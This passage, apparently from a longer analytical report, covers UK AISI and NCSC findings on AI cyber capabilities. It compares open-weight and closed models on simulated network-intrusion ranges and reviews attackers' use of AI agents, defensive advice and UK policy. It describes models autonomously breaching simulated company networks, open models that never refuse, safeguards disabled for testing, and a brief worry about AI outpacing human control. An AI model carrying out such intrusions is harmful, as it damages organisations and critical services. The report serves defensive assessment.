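So far they seem to have kept up. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and it completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. Mythos Preview first did this in April, so the lag by this measure was about three months. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone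 gives it initial access.

Kimi K3 was weaker overall than that one success suggests. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which put it about five months behind. The best American models by then averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

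The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If Moonshot did this and mostly copied answers on general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have learned less about hacking. Safeguards on closed models would then also slow down open models, because developers can't copy answers that a closed model refuses to give.

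Any such effect did not last long. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its files in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges that have stronger defences than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 came out after the April jumps, so an open model has probably now matched them. AISI says the gap "has broadly held". Moonshot released its model four months after Mythos 5 came out and published the files a month later.

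One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These are too few runs to show that the models are equally good. A model with a true success rate of 10% would succeed in at least three of ten runs about 7% of the time, and one with a rate of 50% would succeed in two or fewer about 5% of the time.

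*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of a successful Kimi run at about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the total cost per success, including failures, would be about $140. AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards to test it, but it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi never refused.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking by cutting hacking data before releasing the files. This should be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because the model has less knowledge to unlock. But if hacking ability is largely a by-product of programming ability, as AISI thinks, cutting the data leaves much of that ability in place. The model might also have done better without the cut, so a less careful developer could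 shorten the lag.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy. These were the first published results on the range for models from companies other than OpenAI, and they fit the projection. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model published in November should be about as good as closed models released between April and July, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, also failed. Open models released in early 2027 will be a better test. If none can complete it by the summer, the lag has probably grown, or developers have stopped publishing their best models.

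Judging by AISI's figures, restricting closed models can keep a capability from attackers for several months, but probably not for good. Defenders with access to those models can use that time to find and repair flaws. Some commentators go further than the figures support and say the remaining gap between open and closed models hardly matters. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that the progress of open models had overtaken the debate about restricting closed ones.

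### What are attackers doing now?

Criminals can do harm with models much less capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers turn models into agents with software written for authorised security testing. They can run it cheaply with open models, or with closed models they reach through illegal resellers.

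The NCSC says that the weaknesses involved are familiar and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. AI makes the work faster and cheaper. An agent can search a company's systems thoroughly, learn from its failures immediately, and take only minutes to find a forgotten key that might previously have gone unnoticed for years. In Zero Energy, by contrast, the models had to find a way through defences that experts had checked.

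Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of these attacks led to downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for further activity. According to Martin, one of these programs was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC's warning seems to conflict with earlier reports. In September Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), officials were still waiting for such a rise in attacks in early November.

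Both findings can be true, because the surge in patches reflects new flaws that developers are finding and repairing, while the attacks the NCSC describes use old weaknesses. AI-assisted attacks could also increase by more than the total number of attacks if attackers who used to work by hand have started using agents. Part of the increase may come from investigators getting better at recognising an agent's traces. The attacks are currently noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools might be quieter.

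The public evidence does not show that criminals have anything like the ability AISI measured on Zero Energy, or that they would use it immediately if they had it. A gang would still need to set up the model, choose victims and find a way to make money from the access. But software for running agents is already in circulation, so a gang might need to do little more than switch to a better model.

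Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, so it can keep trying without human help. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has made them safer, and a bad change to a live system can shut down the business they protect. A person therefore has to approve many defensive actions, which makes defence slower to automate.

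### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

Responding to the Zero Energy result, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet its basic standards. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC also thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. The NCSC did not present the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

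In one of its earlier, longer-range forecasts, which ran to 2027, the NCSC said AI tools would "highly likely" give more states and other groups the ability to break into computers. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The NCSC seems to have been right, given the range of groups that now use these tools.

The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. The NCSC bases such assessments partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, similarly says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient, and to let them operate on a larger scale.

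The most specific warning concerns critical infrastructure, such as power and water. *Cyber chief* (2026) reports that when the NCSC launched the review in November, it said Britain faced AI-powered attacks on these services within two years. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, gives the date as 2028.

The capability could arrive earlier than that. In May AISI reported that a closed model had completed Cooling Tower, its simulation of an industrial network. If open models trail closed ones by the same four to seven months, one might do this by the end of 2026. But Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and a model attacking a real industrial site would often also have to deal with unusual equipment and physical safety systems. The NCSC's date also has to include the time between a model becoming capable of such an attack and somebody deciding to carry one out.

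## What should organisations do, and will it be enough?

The NCSC advises organisations to take whatever they can off the internet, repair the rest within hours, retire systems they cannot maintain, and practise for a break-in. These steps would make most organisations much harder to attack, especially with the open-weight models available today. They may not keep out a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lot would then depend on whether somebody noticed the intruder in time.

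### Old risks at a new price

Peter Haigh published the NCSC's advice on 1 December, the same day AISI released its results. According to KBY Technologies, he called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability". By 陈's account, Haigh warned that the newest models could, and perhaps would, break into some British networks. 陈 says he based this on the standard of security the NCSC usually finds in companies, so the warning is as much about those companies as about Zero Energy.

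The NCSC also thinks that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. In a risk assessment, a company estimates how likely and how harmful each danger is, and decides which ones to accept. Suppose a company knew in 2025 that an expert could break into one of its old servers with 80 hours of work. At $100 an hour, the attack would cost $8,000, so the company might reasonably have assumed that nobody would bother. If a model can do that work for $200, the same server becomes worth attacking for a much smaller reward.

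### Taking systems off the internet

The NCSC's first priority is equipment that outsiders can reach over the internet. It wants organisations to disconnect anything that does not need to be exposed. For the rest, it asks whether they know what is exposed, can maintain those systems fast enough, would detect suspicious activity, and could isolate and recover a system after an attack.

A human attacker with limited time might look at a few of a company's systems and move on, but an agent that is cheap to run can examine all of them. If each system has a 2% chance of containing a flaw the agent can use, a company with 50 systems online has a 64% chance of exposing at least one. Reducing the number of systems online to ten lowers that chance to 18%. The real improvement might be smaller, because the systems a company can't disconnect are often its most complicated.

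The NCSC suggests moving many of the remaining systems behind a central login check or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for authorised users. This leaves the company with fewer entry points to guard, but attackers will concentrate on them, and the equipment that controls them also needs maintenance. KBY Technologies gives the example of a generation of SonicWall firewalls (devices that filter network traffic) that the manufacturer no longer supports.

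Zero Energy can't show how much any of this would help, because the configuration error let the models skip the company's outer machines.

### Patching within hours

Patching a system means installing an update that repairs a flaw in it. For systems that stay online, the NCSC wants this done "within hours (rather than days)". Once an update reveals a flaw, attackers can start looking for a way to use it against anyone who has not installed the update.

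Suppose 20 serious flaws a year affect a company's online systems, and attackers need five hours after each update to work out an attack. If the company takes two weeks to install each update, it is vulnerable for about 276 days a year, assuming the gaps don't overlap. If it takes one day, it is vulnerable for about 16 days, and if it takes four hours, it is never vulnerable to these attacks. If attackers needed a week, installing updates within a day would also prevent these attacks. Patching within days can therefore be a sensible policy, but only if attackers are slow.

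Known flaws are a large part of the problem. Martin, citing the NCSC's annual review, reports that even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch. But fast patching doesn't fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about, or a wrong setting like the one on Zero Energy.

Organisations will also have more work to do. The NCSC told them in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) to expect a wave of updates addressing decades of "technical debt", the faults and shortcuts that build up in old software. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major technology companies were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

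### The cost of haste

An update can break the system it is meant to protect, so many companies test updates first. In November 2026 the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* described a week of outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The American government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching.

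Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes an August letter from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The chair warned that more flaws and faster patching could themselves cause disruption if companies did not safely adapt their testing and recovery processes.

Whether it is worth installing updates immediately depends on how likely an attack is. For example, a company that installs 200 updates a year might find that one in 100 causes an outage if installed immediately, but only one in 1,000 if tested for a week first. Installing them immediately would then cause 1.8 extra outages a year, which would cost £90,000 at £50,000 each. If a serious break-in would cost £5 million, this is worthwhile once it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 1.8 percentage points. A company that was right to wait in 2024 could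 therefore be right to hurry now if attacks have become more likely, even if its outage figures are the same.

The NCSC's deadline of hours is for internet-facing systems, which limits the damage a bad update can do. A company can also install an update on a few machines first and keep a quick way to undo it. Taking systems offline reduces the number it has to patch in a hurry.

### Retiring old systems and practising for a break-in

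The NCSC wants organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing system that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Until then, they should assume that an attacker may already control the system. They should therefore limit what it can reach, so that an intruder gains little from it.

An unsupported system gets easier to attack every year, because people keep finding flaws in it and nobody repairs them. This mattered less when an attacker needed rare knowledge of an obsolete product. A model may have been trained on the product's manual and can work through a long list of known flaws. But replacing old systems is probably the most expensive part of the advice. A hospital cannot easily discard a working scanner just because the computer inside it is out of date, so it may have to cut the scanner off from most of the network instead. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap",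 including by companies that kept obsolete systems running to save money.

Across the rest of the network, the NCSC recommends replacing passwords with passkeys, which are secret keys stored on a user's device. A fake website can't trick an employee into typing in a passkey the way it can with a password. Where passkeys are not available, the NCSC wants a second proof of identity, particularly for administrators and people who log in remotely.

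The NCSC also tells organisations to test their backups and rehearse their response to an attack. If GPT-6.2 Astra had started its median run at 6pm, it would have finished at about 9:24 the next morning, when many office staff have just arrived. Its fastest run would have ended before midnight. A company therefore needs to decide in advance who may disconnect an important system at night without a director's approval. A rehearsal can reveal that a backup does not work, or that the emergency phone numbers are stored on the network that has gone down.

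### Are the old measures enough?

Haigh said the measures are not new, but carrying them out has become urgent. According to 陈, the most important thing is to give attackers as few opportunities as possible, whether or not they use AI.

Zero Energy seems to be a counterexample, though not a conclusive one. A company that spends a year reaching the same standard will still have a network that the Astra models could defeat under the same conditions. But the range had old software and no active defenders, so it did not follow all of Haigh's advice. For much the same reasons, the test can't settle Hutchins's similar claim.

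The results for other models support Haigh better. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model AISI had tested by early December, sometimes broke into Doing Life, AISI's range with basic security, but could not complete Zero Energy. Zero Energy's more careful protection seems to have stopped it. That protection may stop working against open-weight models released in 2027, but a company that improves its security now would at least be safer until then.

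I would change Haigh's claim slightly. The measures are old, but their relative importance has probably changed. When few attackers could get through a well-protected network, a company could reasonably spend most of its security budget on keeping intruders out. If a model can find a route that three groups of experts missed, the company should spend more on detecting intruders and limiting what they can do.

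Active defenders might help a lot, because they know the network and can set traps in it. For example, a company can create fake accounts that no employee has any reason to use, so any attempt to log in to one is almost certainly an attack. If one account in ten is fake and an intruder tries 20 at random, it has only a 12% chance of avoiding them all. A careful intruder might learn to recognise the fakes, and the alarm only helps if someone responds to it. Still, an agent that works by trial and error would have to be much more cautious, and therefore slower.

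### Who gains more from AI?

The NCSC's experts disagree somewhat about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon thinks attackers can use AI more freely for now, partly because they get a clear signal of success. According to Martin, Chismon cites the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that an attacker's problems are all technical and a defender's are all political. For instance, an administrator who wants to shut down a risky service has to persuade the people who depend on it.

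Martin reports that Chismon does not think AI agents are ready to defend networks by themselves, but that he tells organisations not to wait for them. He suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports about new threats for human analysts. Before automating more, organisations should consider how many systems an action would affect, how harmful a mistake would be, how important the systems are, how predictable the result is, and whether anyone could undo it. Blocking one suspicious login for ten minutes does well on all five counts, while changing the main firewall's rules does badly on most.

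Six weeks later, the NCSC said in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". They own the network, can install monitoring wherever they like, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. It added that defenders will benefit from this only with investment and clear direction.

The British government has begun to test the idea. Project DROMOS, which uses AI to look for weaknesses in government networks, started as a four-week trial. The government then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. Two larger schemes are to follow. The NCSC plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will initially detect and block attacks.

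AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes joint work with the NCSC on three uses of AI for defenders: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Chismon's objection applies mainly to automating the response. A defender who uses a model to look for flaws gets the same clear signal as an attacker and can test each flaw on a copy of the system, where a mistake does no harm.

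Software developers can gain the most from this. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the developer's model finds 90 before release. If an attacker's model independently finds 90% of those that remain, the attacker has nine flaws to use instead of 90. If both sides use the same model, it will tend to miss the same flaws, so the attacker will probably find fewer. But one flaw may be enough for an attack, and the repairs protect only customers who install them.

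Organisations that use the software have a harder job. If a scan finds 300 possible problems and each takes two hours to check and repair, one employee needs about four months to finish. An attacker who runs the same scan can start with whichever problem looks easiest.

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argued in a commentary on Claude Mythos that if both sides have similar tools, the advantage would shift to areas where people still add something beyond AI, such as niche skills or attacks by insiders.

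Chismon and the annual review are both probably right, but over different periods. Attackers can switch to a better model in a day, while organisations may need years to replace old equipment, so attackers will probably gain more at first. Defenders could catch up as developers use AI to remove old flaws faster than they add new ones. Catching up may take a long time if AI also leads developers to write much more software with less checking.

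### The political response

The day before AISI published its results, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must keep control of AI. 陈 reports that he called for international "red lines". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the official English account from the Prime Minister's Office, uses the phrase in its title instead.

Burnham proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies. He also wanted developers to keep powerful models away from "bad actors", which would be hard to reconcile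 with open-weight releases.

He hopes to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20 summit of major economies in November 2027. By the estimates of AISI and the NCSC, open models will probably match GPT-6 Astra well before then. A compact would also have little effect on OpenAI's models without American support, because OpenAI is an American company.

Burnham was mainly worried about a different danger from the one AISI measured on Zero Energy. The passages he read from an AISI letter are about AI that builds better AI and advances faster than people can control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that current safety techniques "have significant limitations".

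Burnham did connect AI with hacking when discussing a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him saying the attack was "enabled using AI tools". His office said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI had been used, and that investigations were continuing. Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

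The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the government's main legislation on the subject, would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and outside IT providers, and make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment from 19 October that is meant to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Martin's (2026) *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* reports that a House of Lords committee still found the bill too weak in November. By then the bill had been in development for more than five years.

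On 2 December, soon after the test results, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disrupted their first (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office announced plans to ban schools, councils and hospitals from paying ransoms to hackers (*Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). On 5 December, SecurityWeek reported that Britain's spy chief had urged AI developers to open their laboratories to testing (*British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead*, 2026).

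No new policy seems to have followed from the test. The ransom ban is part of the National Cyber Action Plan, which the government first planned to publish by the end of 2025, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, so ministers may have known the result before Burnham spoke, but none of the measures he announced depended on it. The government could still respond to the result in the action plan, which it scheduled for 9 December.
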